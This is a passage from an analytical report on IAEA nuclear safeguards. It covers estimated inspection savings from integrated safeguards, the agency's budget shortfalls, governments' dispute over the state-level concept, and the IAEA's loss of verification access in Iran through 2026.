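The narrower inspection-count models also imply a smaller saving. They give 9.5 fewer inspections per State, or about 660 across 69 States. To save 12,200 person-days, each of those inspections would have had to take more than 18 person-days. In 2023 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, which took under five calendar days each on average. At that average, 660 fewer inspections would save about 3,100 days. The IAEA could also have saved time by shortening the remaining inspections, but hardly enough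 to account for the difference.

The coefficient for the Additional Protocol fails a similar test. If each protocol added 176 person-days a year, the 142 in force in March 2024 would account for about 25,000, far more than the IAEA's total person-days in the field.

### What yearly totals cannot show

The coefficients are probably too large because the variables rose together. The numbers of Additional Protocols, remote data streams and States under integrated safeguards were all at or near zero until the late 1990s and mostly grew afterwards. Their effects are hard to tell apart with only 43 yearly totals.

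Suppose that in every year exactly half the States with an Additional Protocol were also under integrated safeguards. With 140 protocols and 70 States under integrated safeguards, two very different pairs of coefficients would give the same total:

| Days added per protocol | Days saved per State under integrated safeguards | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| 176 | 176 | 24,640 − 12,320 = 12,320 more |
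| 98 | 20 | 13,720 − 1,400 = 12,320 more |

The two pairs would also agree in every other year, so more such data could not show which was right. In reality the numbers did not move exactly in step, so we can use the regression to distinguish between the pairs. But the result depends on the years in which the numbers diverged, and anything else that changed the workload in those years can distort it.

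The regression has no variable for exceptional tasks such as the IAEA's work in Iran. To verify the 2015 nuclear deal, the agency set up an office of more than 250 staff, most of them transferred from other safeguards work. Including the calendar year in the regression does not account for such tasks, because it corrects only for growth at a constant rate.

Counting States also gives each one the same weight. Ukraine, with four nuclear power plants, no longer has the broader conclusion. Morocco, which has no power reactors, received it for the first time in 2024, according to the IAEA. Replacing Ukraine with Morocco leaves the count unchanged, but the IAEA has much less inspection work to save in Morocco.

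A better test would follow each State before and after it came under integrated safeguards, and compare it with similar States not yet under them. States made the change in different years, so worldwide events such as the pandemic would affect both groups. This test would require inspection days for each State, whereas the regression used only worldwide totals.

The regression also supports the trade less than its main result suggests. A State under integrated safeguards still has an Additional Protocol, so the coefficients for both apply to it. They are nearly equal and opposite, so the IAEA would spend about as many days there as before the protocol. The author expects the extra work under a protocol to be temporary, since the IAEA has the most questions to resolve in the years before it draws the broader conclusion. The model cannot test this because it does not account for how long a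 protocol has been in force.

### Smaller estimates from people close to the work

Xerri and Nackaerts estimated in 2004 that integrated safeguards would save about 5 per cent of all person-days of inspection, and about 20 per cent at reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel. Few States were under integrated safeguards at the time, so these were largely forecasts. If all the savings came from such reactors and fuel plants, those facilities must have accounted for about a quarter of total effort:

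0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25

The rest went to places such as reprocessing and enrichment plants, where the IAEA had less room to cut, as Japan's figures also suggest.

Cooley, the former IAEA official, and three co-authors estimated in 2022 that ending the quarterly inspections at light-water reactors had saved "several hundred days of inspection". Their figure does not cover savings at other kinds of facility.

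The two estimates are compatible. Five per cent of 14,000 days is 700, about one-seventeenth of the saving the regression implies. Both estimates come from people with a professional interest in safeguards, and neither is a published IAEA count, but they start from the inspections the agency actually dropped. A worldwide saving of 500 to 1,000 days a year is therefore a reasonable guess, unlike one of 12,000. The saving could be higher because the IAEA has brought more States under integrated safeguards since 2004.

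### Work moved to headquarters

Person-days of inspection don't include the work of analysts in Vienna. Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA needs that work to justify fewer visits, so a fall in person-days overstates the saving in staff time.

The field samples also create laboratory work. According to Xinhua, the IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025. Some came from ordinary checks on declared material, so the wider search for undeclared activity accounts for only part of that work.

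Extra analysis at headquarters could easily use up the time saved on inspections, as a rough calculation shows. If the IAEA saves 700 person-days of inspection a year, and each would have required two further days for travel, preparation and reports, the total saving is 2,100 working days. That is the time of between nine and ten full-time employees, at 220 working days a year. It allows 28 days of extra analysis for each of the 75 States with the broader conclusion. Analysts could easily need more than that for a State with a large nuclear industry.

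However, the IAEA would do much of this analysis anyway, because it evaluates States whether or not they are under integrated safeguards. If those costs are unavoidable, fewer visits save money. But if the IAEA does the analysis mainly to visit less, the trade may cost more than it saves. The agency's published figures do not show which is closer to the truth.

Budget shares give a broader picture because they include work at headquarters. In 2014 the 53 States that the IAEA had under integrated safeguards held 75 per cent of the nuclear material under safeguards and took about 50 per cent of the safeguards budget. All other States together held 25 per cent of the material and took the other half of the budget, so the IAEA spent three times as much on them per unit of material:

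(50 ÷ 25) ÷ (50 ÷ 75) = 3

This group included States with comprehensive agreements that had not received the broader conclusion or had no Additional Protocol. It also included India, Israel and Pakistan, where the IAEA safeguards only specified items, and the five recognized nuclear-weapon States, where it inspects selected facilities. Some of these States were expensive for reasons unrelated to integrated safeguards, such as unresolved questions about past nuclear work.

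The amount of material is also a poor measure of inspection work. When a reactor adds spent fuel to a pool that inspectors already visit, the IAEA needs little extra time to check it. States with many power reactors would therefore have a low cost per unit of material even under the old schedule. Measuring the saving would require the same States' share of the budget before they came under integrated safeguards.

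### The record for 2025

According to IAEA and European Union counts, the number of States with the broader conclusion rose from 70 for 2022 to 75 for 2024 and then stayed at 75, while the number still under evaluation rose from 61 to 63.

Completing these evaluations would probably save little inspection time. Of the 37 States that had an Additional Protocol but no broader conclusion in 2022, only 11 had nuclear fuel-cycle activities. The other 26 had little or no nuclear material, and the IAEA rarely visits such States, so it has few visits to cut. Bringing the 11 under integrated safeguards could save more, but the IAEA would first have to spend several years examining them more closely.

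Meanwhile, the IAEA's workload keeps growing. In the five years before August 2014, the amount of material under safeguards rose by 14 per cent, and the IAEA added 136 facilities and other locations. It reported further growth in both for 2024. Yet it carried out nearly 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2025, compared with more than 3,000 in 2024. These figures are weak evidence of a decline because they are rounded and include more than routine inspections.

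### Cuts forced by a lack of money

The IAEA has had to limit its spending for decades, regardless of what it knew about particular States. In the 1980s the Geneva Group, an informal group of the largest contributors to the United Nations system, pressed for "zero real growth", under which budgets rise only with inflation. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (nuclear-news, 2026) describes how this later became "zero nominal growth", which allows no increase even for inflation.

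With 3 per cent inflation, a frozen budget loses about 14 per cent of its purchasing power in five years. If the amount of nuclear material also grows by 14 per cent, as it did before 2014, the IAEA has about 24 per cent less to spend on each unit of material.

Late payments have made the problem more urgent. The IAEA ran short of cash in 2023, but says that payments from member States restored its finances in 2024. By November 2025 the Director General was again reporting a serious shortage, according to the EU (2025). Unpaid contributions to the regular budget had risen to €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the IAEA had charged its members for 2025, an increase the EU called "unprecedented".

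In June 2026 the Director General told the Board that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid (EU, 2026). The United States and China together owe about 45 per cent of the annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late. In September the nuclear-news article described the crisis as ongoing.

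The IAEA has proposed a larger reserve, equal to one-twelfth of its regular budget, and the EU supports the plan. The reserve would cover about one month of spending, or a quarter of the unpaid €124.2 million. It could help the agency through a short delay in payments, but not through a year in which a major contributor paid nothing.

There appears to be no public evidence that the IAEA cancelled inspections because of the shortfall. It had looked for savings elsewhere, including in staff benefits. But if it had to cancel visits, the effect on safeguards would be very different from that of integrated safeguards, even if person-days fell by the same amount.

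A cash shortage does not improve the IAEA's knowledge of any State, and it may reduce spending on the satellite images, samples and analysts that justified the earlier cuts in inspections. In the simple model for spent fuel, cutting the chance of timely detection at the reactor from 90 to 20 per cent raises the chance of missing the whole path from 10 to 80 per cent if no search for hidden plants makes up for the dropped visits.

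The regression cannot separate the two kinds of cut because it omits the regular budget. If a tight budget held down inspections while more States came under integrated safeguards, the estimated effect of integrated safeguards could include reductions caused by the budget. The IAEA counts a smaller workload as greater efficiency only if safeguards remain as effective as before. Person-days and budget shares do not measure effectiveness, so they cannot show on their own whether efficiency improved.

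Figures for individual States would make it easier to tell whether a lack of money forced the IAEA to cut inspections. If visits fell mainly in States with the broader conclusion, or at plants that had begun to file better information, the trade of inspections for information could explain the drop. A lack of money would be the more likely cause if visits also fell in States where the IAEA still had open questions and had gained no new information.

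## The dispute among governments over the state-level concept

Under the Safeguards Criteria, any government could work out how often inspectors would visit a given type of reactor, in its own country or a rival's. The state-level concept made the number of visits depend partly on what IAEA staff concluded about each State. From 2012 several governments, led by Russia, demanded to know who controlled the staff and what evidence they used. Other critics accepted the concept but wanted proof that fewer visits had not weakened safeguards.

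### Why governments objected in 2012

The state-level concept was about ten years old when the Board met in June 2012, but Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* found no serious challenge to it before that meeting.

Mayhew interviewed former diplomats and IAEA staff, who pointed to several causes of the dispute. In 2010 Herman Nackaerts, then head of safeguards, called for more customized inspection plans, and some governments mistook this long-standing practice for a new one. The IAEA's safeguards report for 2011, presented in June 2012, may have strengthened that impression because it gave more working details than the previous year's. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance based largely on American intelligence, and this made some governments uneasy about such information.

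The IAEA made the dispute worse by calling its safeguards "information-driven", which critics took to mean that intelligence agencies would steer inspections. John Carlson, an Australian safeguards expert, told Mayhew that the IAEA's advisers had considered the term as an alternative to "risk-informed", which they feared would sound subjective. The IAEA stopped using "information-driven" after 2011.

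Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, linked Russia's stance to a July 2012 speech in which President Putin told ambassadors to defend national interests more vigorously. Russian diplomats also knew that former staff of American government laboratories and agencies had guided much of the IAEA's work on safeguards. The speech came after the June Board meeting, so it cannot have started the dispute, but it may have hardened Russia's position.

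Russia had little to fear from the concept at home. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Rockwood, who was responsible for the legal side of safeguards at the IAEA until 2013, called Russia's challenge to the concept particularly surprising, because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon State, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement.

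Other governments shared some of Russia's concerns. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed officials from 16 countries for its 2013 review, *Safeguards, Nuclear Security, and Fuel Bank Programs*. Officials from one country warned against giving the IAEA "a blank check", and others doubted that the agency could draw sound conclusions without clearly defined criteria. IAEA officials told GAO that they did not intend to give countries specific details of how they would apply the concept.

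Japan, Germany and Canada, which had traditionally received most of the inspections, supported the concept. In Canada, inspection effort fell by about 900 person-days, from 1,337 in 2004 to 436 in 2011. Insiders' estimates imply a drop of only 500 to 1,000 person-days for the whole world, so the worldwide reduction is probably larger than those estimates. However, 2004 was a peak year, and GAO did not separate the effect of integrated safeguards from other changes.

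### The reports of 2013 and 2014

In September 2012 the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all IAEA member States, asked Director General Yukiya Amano to explain the concept to the Board. He delivered an 11-page report in August 2013. According to Rockwood, the report met a "decidedly vitriolic response". Mayhew's interviewees recalled one senior official telling the Board that integrated safeguards and the state-level concept were different, and another saying they were the same.

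The Board took note of the report, and Amano promised a longer one. Tero Varjoranta, who became head of safeguards that October, spent much of the following year consulting governments. His staff collected their questions and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. The second report, of more than 60 pages, appeared in August 2014 and was much better received, even by some of the loudest critics.

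Russia accepted many of its assurances but still had objections. Its ambassador Grigory Berdennikov set these out at an IAEA symposium in October 2014.

### Whether judgement lets in political bias

In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Berdennikov (2014) argued that the Safeguards Criteria were hard to manipulate for political ends because a State's nuclear material and facilities determined how much checking it received. He added that once staff could adjust the effort for each State, governments might use the IAEA to pressure some countries and reward others for "their political loyalty".

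The IAEA replied that staff could consider only six State-specific factors, all factual, and would not use them to grade States. Berdennikov answered that the list was still incomplete. The IAEA had given only examples of what each factor covered, which left room to change the list without the Board's approval. Russia considered two of the factors subjective: a State's cooperation and the IAEA's own experience there. A third, the State's nuclear fuel cycle and "related technical capabilities", could cover almost anything.

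The IAEA listed observable signs of cooperation, such as whether a State reported on time, admitted inspectors, answered questions and issued visas. Mayhew considers these measurable, since each leaves a date on record. But dates don't show why a State was late. If two States each report a month late, one because of new software and the other after inspectors have asked about missing material, a sensible planner would respond to them differently. A rule requiring the same response to both would bring back the checklist. Russia was therefore right that the concept depends on judgement, and the IAEA can only try to make that judgement consistent through standard procedures, teams of evaluators and internal review. Governments cannot test the result themselves, because the plans are internal.

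Some governments also feared that the factor covering national accounting systems would count against developing countries. One State that was about to come under integrated safeguards worried that it could lose the broader conclusion because of a weak system. Mayhew replies that the factors are not minimum requirements. If a State's accounting is weak, the IAEA does more checking and offers training. But Mayhew concedes that the IAEA might conceivably lack the resources for the extra checks and so fail to draw the conclusion in a particular year.

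Russia also wanted a guarantee that reductions in one group of States would not lead to more inspections in another. In 2014 the IAEA gave an assurance that it did not aim "to shift verification effort from one group of States to another". In 2013 its officials had told GAO that the concept might not save money overall but would move resources towards "any issues of safeguards concern".

A simple example shows how these statements can conflict. Suppose the IAEA spends 700 days a year in States with the broader conclusion and 300 in all others, then halves its effort in the first group:

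| | States with the broader conclusion | All other States | Share spent in other States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 700 days | 300 days | 30% |
| After, if the IAEA saves the days | 350 days | 300 days | 46% |
| After, if it spends them in other States | 350 days | 650 days | 65% |

If the IAEA saves the inspection days, the other States receive a larger share of inspections but no additional ones, which is consistent with the assurance. If it uses the days in those States instead, their inspections more than double. Most "issues of safeguards concern" are probably in States without the broader conclusion, because an open question can prevent a State from receiving it. Moving effort to those issues would then mean moving it from States with the broader conclusion to States without it.

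### Information from other governments

The IAEA uses some information from third parties, mainly governments reporting on other governments. Berdennikov warned that these governments could make false allegations to put pressure on a rival, or use inspectors to check what their spies had told them. Russia wanted the IAEA to accept such information only if the source provided it officially and openly. The Secretariat, meaning the Director General and staff, would also have to disclose where the information came from and defend it before the Board.

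The IAEA answered that nearly all its information comes from the inspected States and its own activities, and that it examines the rest critically. Mayhew quotes a 2019 speech in which Amano said that third-party information had sometimes proved "simply wrong". If the IAEA considers such information broadly credible, staff ask the State for an explanation or for access; otherwise they take no action. When the United States used falsified information to justify invading Iraq, the IAEA soon concluded that the information was "not authentic".

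Russia had supplied such information itself. Hibbs recalls that in the early 1990s it disclosed nuclear-weapons work by South Africa's former apartheid government. In 2002 Russia gave the IAEA information that supported the agency's doubts about American claims that Iraq had restarted its weapons programme. Hibbs nevertheless thought that Russia had asked good questions and that the IAEA had to answer them.

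Full disclosure would lead many governments to stop sharing intelligence with the IAEA, because they usually want to hide how they obtain it. An accused State would also learn what the IAEA knew and could use this to hide evidence.

But a false tip can do harm even if the IAEA never relies on it for a finding. For example, a tip might make an allegation about a workshop that the State has since demolished. The State denies it, and inspectors have nothing left to sample. If the IAEA considers the tip credible, it may be unable to confirm or dismiss it, and the open question can delay the broader conclusion. The State would then remain on its full inspection schedule because of something that never happened. The IAEA therefore needs a clear standard for closing such questions as well as opening them.

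A more modest proposal came from the Russian-American dialogue that the Nuclear Threat Initiative helped organize in 2019 and 2020. Berdennikov took part. The dialogue's chairs, Anton Khlopkov and Corey Hinderstein, report that participants would let the IAEA use outside information to decide what to check, but would require it to rely on its own findings to reach a conclusion. Participants also wanted the IAEA to explain its review process better, and some suggested a standard protocol for receiving outside information.

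### Who decides, and what the agreements allow

At the 2012 General Conference, Russia accused the Secretariat of deciding on inspection plans "behind closed doors". Berdennikov later argued that the Board and the General Conference had every right to set the main rules. Mayhew disagrees, arguing that the IAEA needed Board approval for a new legal instrument such as the Model Additional Protocol but could change its inspection methods without it.

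The Board never formally approved the concept. It took note of the 2013 report, and in 2014 it took note of the second report and the Director General's assurances. Mayhew writes that taking note usually counts as approval at the IAEA. Rockwood considers it a neutral acknowledgement, and Russia agreed with her on this point. The IAEA could therefore continue with the concept, but its critics could still say they had never endorsed it.

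A second legal argument worried Rockwood more. Some governments claimed that the IAEA could verify the completeness of a State's declarations only under an Additional Protocol. Others accepted that it could follow up signs of undeclared activity but denied that it could go looking for them. Rockwood replied that the right comes from the comprehensive safeguards agreement itself, which covers all nuclear material. When governments negotiated the model text in 1970 and 1971, they rejected a proposal to limit inspection to material the State had reported. The Board also asked the IAEA to verify completeness in South Africa and North Korea years before the Protocol existed.

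In Rockwood's view, the Protocol gives the IAEA better tools for something it already has the right to do. Valery Bytchkov, who wrote about performance targets with Cooley, similarly told Mayhew that the first part of the model agreement contains the authority needed for the state-level concept. He said the IAEA needed a further instrument because the procedures in the second part are designed for individual facilities.

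Rockwood feared that critics of the state-level concept would reopen this older question. If governments accepted the narrower reading, a State without a Protocol in force, such as Iran, could prevent the IAEA from investigating signs of undeclared work. Inspectors would again mainly check what States chose to declare, as they did in Iraq before 1991.

### States without an Additional Protocol

Some governments suspected that the concept was a way to impose the Protocol on States that had not accepted it, or to punish them for refusing. In its 2013 report, the IAEA described how it would treat each group:

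| State's position | What the IAEA covers each year | Main basis for the amount of checking at declared sites |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement only | all objectives on all plausible paths to a weapon | Safeguards Criteria |
| Agreement and Additional Protocol, but no broader conclusion | all objectives on all plausible paths | Safeguards Criteria |
| Agreement, Additional Protocol and broader conclusion | selected objectives on selected paths | priority of each objective |

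States without a Protocol would thus keep roughly the same inspections, and the IAEA did not expect the amount to change from year to year. In the earlier example of ten power reactors, inspectors would still visit such a State 40 times a year, compared with about 12 times for a State under integrated safeguards. The first State would receive no more visits than before, though it might call the difference a penalty.

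The IAEA reserved the right to do more, within the limits of the agreement, if it found an anomaly. Russia objected that this could become an "endless quest". Russia wanted the agency to ask the State for an explanation first and, if the answer was unsatisfactory, to take the matter to the Board. Russia's delegate told a committee of the General Conference in September 2014 that the Secretariat could not step up its safeguards work on its own authority in such a case.

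This would protect a State from open-ended investigation, but it could also cause dangerous delay. Hibbs describes the Board's meetings as quarterly, so the wait for the next one could be almost three months, longer than the one-month timeliness goal for separated plutonium. Diplomats would also have to decide whether inspectors should do more, which could easily make the decision more political.

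### Australia's objection to one sentence

At the same committee meeting, governments were drafting the yearly resolution on safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015), Russia proposed a sentence saying that accounts of nuclear material, and inspectors' checks on them, would remain central to safeguards and "continue to be the primary basis for drawing conclusions".

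Australia rejected this, saying it was wrong to suggest that accountancy was the primary basis for conclusions. Canada proposed limiting the claim to conclusions "on the non-diversion of declared nuclear material". Sweden asked for the Secretariat's opinion. The head of safeguards planning preferred Canada's version, which matched the 2014 report.

The difference matters because a State can keep perfect accounts while hiding a whole programme. Suppose all declared material is accounted for, but satellite images and environmental samples point to a secret enrichment plant. Under Russia's wording, the State could argue that its sound accounts should outweigh the other evidence, whereas under Canada's they would settle only whether declared material was missing.

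Russia's proposed sentence would also have weakened the case for fewer inspections, because integrated safeguards require the broader conclusion, which depends on evidence that nuclear material accounts cannot provide. Canada's version protected accountancy as well, since satellite images cannot show whether two fuel assemblies are missing from a pool.

Russia proposed 16 other changes that afternoon. Many repeated assurances from the 2014 report, but some delegations did not want to quote the report selectively, and others preferred only to refer to it. Several delegations refused to accept any change that went beyond the report. In one such change, Russia wanted the Secretariat to defend before the Board the information behind any finding of undeclared activity in an uncooperative State without a Protocol.

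Brazil and Argentina also had no Additional Protocol. Brazil offered a list of eight assurances as a compromise. Argentina still had technical and legal concerns and thought Russia's proposals might help.

The General Conference adopted the resolution by consensus, confirming that the concept created no new rights or obligations. The resolution also called for "close consultation and coordination" with each State and required the State's agreement on practical arrangements for any new measures in the field. Berdennikov called this a serious improvement, because Russia had feared that consultation would mean IAEA staff only informing a government of their plans. A State can now negotiate how inspectors will install a camera, for instance, but the IAEA still decides what it needs to detect.

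### Too little evidence about the results

Governments could judge the IAEA's performance against a known standard under the Safeguards Criteria. Under the state-level concept, the IAEA sets objectives for each State in an internal plan and evaluates for itself whether it has met them. In 2014 it promised to keep measuring its performance and reporting the results to member States.

Participants in the Russian-American dialogue asked the IAEA to add information to its yearly implementation report, including its performance targets and data on effectiveness and efficiency. Several wanted it to revive the Safeguards Technical Report, a classified companion volume that the agency had dropped some years earlier. Some suggested appointing a "safeguards auditor".

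Most of these measures would inform governments, not the public. The yearly implementation report is restricted to member States, although copies have often leaked.

The IAEA has good reason to keep individual plans secret, since a State that knew which paths inspectors were neglecting could use one of them. But it could publish totals, for example that it had planned to meet 600 objectives in States under integrated safeguards and had met 570, or 95 per cent. Governments would also need to know how demanding the objectives were. If the IAEA lowered the required detection probability from 50 to 20 per cent, it could still report meeting 95 per cent of them while detecting far fewer diversions.

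Even the savings were unclear. GAO reports that the IAEA's external auditor found in the accounts for 2011 that the IAEA could not identify any savings from ten years of integrated safeguards "in a transparent and comprehensible manner". A senior IAEA official told GAO that the long-term benefits of the state-level concept were difficult, if not impossible, to quantify.

GAO recommended that the US State Department work with the IAEA to assess the costs and benefits. GAO later marked the recommendation as done on the web page for its *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2013). The State Department had revisited an earlier review of American support for safeguards, which included an assessment of the IAEA's resource needs. GAO does not mention any comparison between the cost of extra analysis and the savings from fewer inspections.

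### What governments settled and what they set aside

Governments allowed the IAEA to continue with the concept. By the end of 2016, it had updated the plans for the 53 States that were under integrated safeguards when the dispute peaked. In 2017, it produced plans for another 62 States, 28 of which had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol. By the end of 2018, it had plans for 130 States, which held 97 per cent of the nuclear material under safeguards in States with comprehensive agreements (IAEA, 2019).

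They also agreed that the concept gives the IAEA no new legal powers, and that the agency cannot use it to obtain the access that only an Additional Protocol provides.

The IAEA took longer to make its State-level planning consistent. In 2018 the Director General sent the Board a report on the lessons learned from State-level plans under integrated safeguards (GOV/2018/20). *Implementation of Safeguards at the State level* describes how the IAEA then extended its internal guidance and procedures to make planning more consistent. The following year the IAEA began the project to standardize its assessments and define its targets better. If staff still needed common standards so long after the first State-level plan, governments had been right to ask whether the IAEA treated similar States alike.

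The 2014 compromise left three of the disputed questions open: what standard outside information must meet, how much weight staff may give to a State's cooperation, and how governments can tell whether reduced inspections are still effective. In 2020 Khlopkov and Hinderstein still saw the disagreements in Board debates and in the yearly safeguards resolutions. They had expected their participants to divide along national lines too, but Russians and Americans who had worked at the IAEA often agreed with each other and disagreed with former officials of their own governments.

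## Iran after declarations and camera data stopped

For several years, Iran gave the IAEA a great deal of extra information under commitments that Iran could suspend. The IAEA had not cut its inspections there in return for wider declarations, because it had never drawn the broader conclusion for Iran. When Iran suspended the commitments in 2021, the IAEA lost much of its ability to detect undeclared activity. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, the IAEA also lost track of declared material.

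### More information and more visits

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally until February 2006, and again from January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal. In that deal, Iran accepted limits and extra monitoring in return for relief from sanctions.

In those later years, Iran also received an unusual number of visits. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) allows a comparison with Japan, which was under integrated safeguards:

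| In 2019 | Iran | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 21 | 125 |
| Inspections | 432 | 279 |
| Person-days of inspection | 1,103 | 1,318 |
| Complementary access visits | 33 | 24 |

Iran accounted for about a fifth of the IAEA's inspections worldwide. Its three enrichment plants received 253 of them, or one at each plant roughly every four days. The IAEA concluded that Iran's declared material remained in peaceful activities that year, but it was still evaluating whether Iran had anything undeclared.

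### What the IAEA lost in 2021 and 2022

The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), Iran has since sent no updated declarations under the protocol, and inspectors have made no complementary access visits. They also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

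The IAEA's cameras kept running for a time, but Iran withheld the recordings. Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* reports that Iran agreed in September 2021 to prolong some of the monitoring, and that Western governments dropped a planned resolution against it. Two months later, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi called further talks in Tehran "inconclusive" in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*.

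The IAEA could no longer detect anything in time, but as long as the recordings existed, it could hope to review them later and reconstruct what the workshops had produced. In June 2022 Iran removed the equipment that the IAEA had used to monitor the deal. After that there was no new footage to recover, even if Iran later cooperated.

| From | What stopped | What the IAEA could no longer establish |
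|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Protocol declarations, complementary access and visits to centrifuge workshops | whether Iran had undeclared activities |
| February 2021 | delivery of camera recordings | current centrifuge production |
| June 2022 | the recording itself | centrifuge production from then on, even in hindsight |
| June 2025 | all inspections at first, and then those at damaged sites | where most of the enriched uranium was |
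| February 2026 | inspections everywhere, with only Bushehr reopened by November | the status of declared material outside Bushehr |

Inspectors could still check declared material until June 2025. In November 2024, the IAEA (2024) said it was regularly inspecting the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz.

### Why inspectors could not count the centrifuges

A workshop that makes centrifuge parts has no nuclear material, so routine inspections do not cover it. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can count the centrifuges that Iran has installed, but not those it has made and put somewhere else:

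centrifuges elsewhere = stock at the last full count + production since − newly installed − scrapped

Suppose Iran had 2,000 centrifuges in storage when the IAEA lost access to the workshops, and inspectors later saw it install 6,000. If none broke, Iran must have made at least 4,000 after that. If it made exactly 4,000, it has none left over, but if it made 7,000, it has 3,000 in a place the IAEA does not know about. Inspectors who visited the enrichment plant every day would still count 6,000 and could not tell which was true.

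Returning to the workshops would not settle the matter either, because inspectors would see only current production. To reconstruct the missing years, they would need records of production and raw material purchases, as well as interviews with staff, and Iran would have to supply most of this. The IAEA has also been unable to count the installed machines since the attacks, so it cannot give any figure for Iran's centrifuges.

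In February 2021 Iran also stopped following a rule that requires a State to send the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older version of the rule normally required this only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA insists that Iran cannot change the rule on its own.

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began that morning and they have never seen the plant. In November 2026, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted the IAEA as saying it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

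### The missing uranium

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA (2025) reports that it stopped all verification in the field for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement. It had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of the month.

Up to that point the IAEA had a good account of Iran's enriched uranium. It estimated the total at 9,874.9 kilograms on 13 June, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this most highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA estimated the other 8 kilograms from information such as operating records.

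For highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. At 60 per cent enrichment, the stock therefore amounts to more than ten significant quantities:

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

Iran would need only a little more enrichment to bring this uranium to weapons grade. By the end of July 2025, the IAEA was telling Iran that the monthly check of the material was overdue. By December 2026, the agency had not checked it for nearly 18 months.

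On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors nevertheless returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the end of August. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the damaged ones. In October and November, inspectors made ten visits to seven undamaged facilities. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium stocks, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

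By mid-February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. These visits were not enough for the IAEA's yearly conclusion, which covers all of a State's declared material. Seven of the damaged facilities had held such material, and Iran had provided neither access to them nor a report on what was left.

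In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without this access and information, it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had still provided neither in June. The IAEA therefore had no basis for drawing even that narrower conclusion for 2025, though it had drawn it for 2019 without the broader one. It had not found that Iran had diverted the uranium, but it could not say where the uranium was.

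This also made the gap in knowledge about centrifuges more serious. When inspectors could verify the 60 per cent uranium every month, they would soon have noticed a shortage if a hidden enrichment plant had been using it. Now Iran could move uranium from the declared stock to an undeclared plant, and the IAEA might detect neither the removal nor the plant.

### Why remote data could not replace access

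Satellite images were the IAEA's main remaining source of information on the damaged sites. They showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent. The vehicles might have been clearing rubble, blocking the entrance or removing uranium. The IAEA could use the images to decide where it most needed to go, but not to determine what was in the tunnels. The images were more useful for identifying damage to buildings, such as the entrance buildings at Natanz in March 2026.

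If the explosions damaged a container, or Iran moved it while the record was interrupted, inspectors have to find it, weigh it and measure the enrichment of its contents. Cameras and seals could not have replaced these new measurements.

Remote monitoring can still be useful at a wrecked site if the State cooperates. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, inspectors could not reach the fuel in three damaged reactors. The IAEA monitored the reactors with remote cameras and unattended radiation detectors, and carried out frequent short-notice inspections and complementary access visits. By the end of 2019, it had re-verified about 83 per cent of the nuclear material on the site at the time of the accident. It still drew the broader conclusion for Japan, although nobody could yet measure the material in the three reactors.

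Iran's damaged sites pose harder problems, because the uranium there is easier to move than melted reactor fuel and the country has faced further attacks. But the comparison suggests that if Iran had let the IAEA control the entrances and install instruments, the agency could have recovered some assurance before it could measure everything.

### Access at the end of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for a second time. Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1 June, but the IAEA had no access to any other facility between the attacks and its June report. It therefore also lost the access to undamaged sites that it had slowly regained.

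In June, Grossi said that a new US-Iran deal required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Those sites were still closed to inspectors in November. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr.

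The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refused that month to discuss a return to monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. It also reports that the IAEA was ready to resume at short notice and suggested "technical and gradual measures". In early December, Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) reported that Iran's nuclear chief said there were no inspectors in the country.

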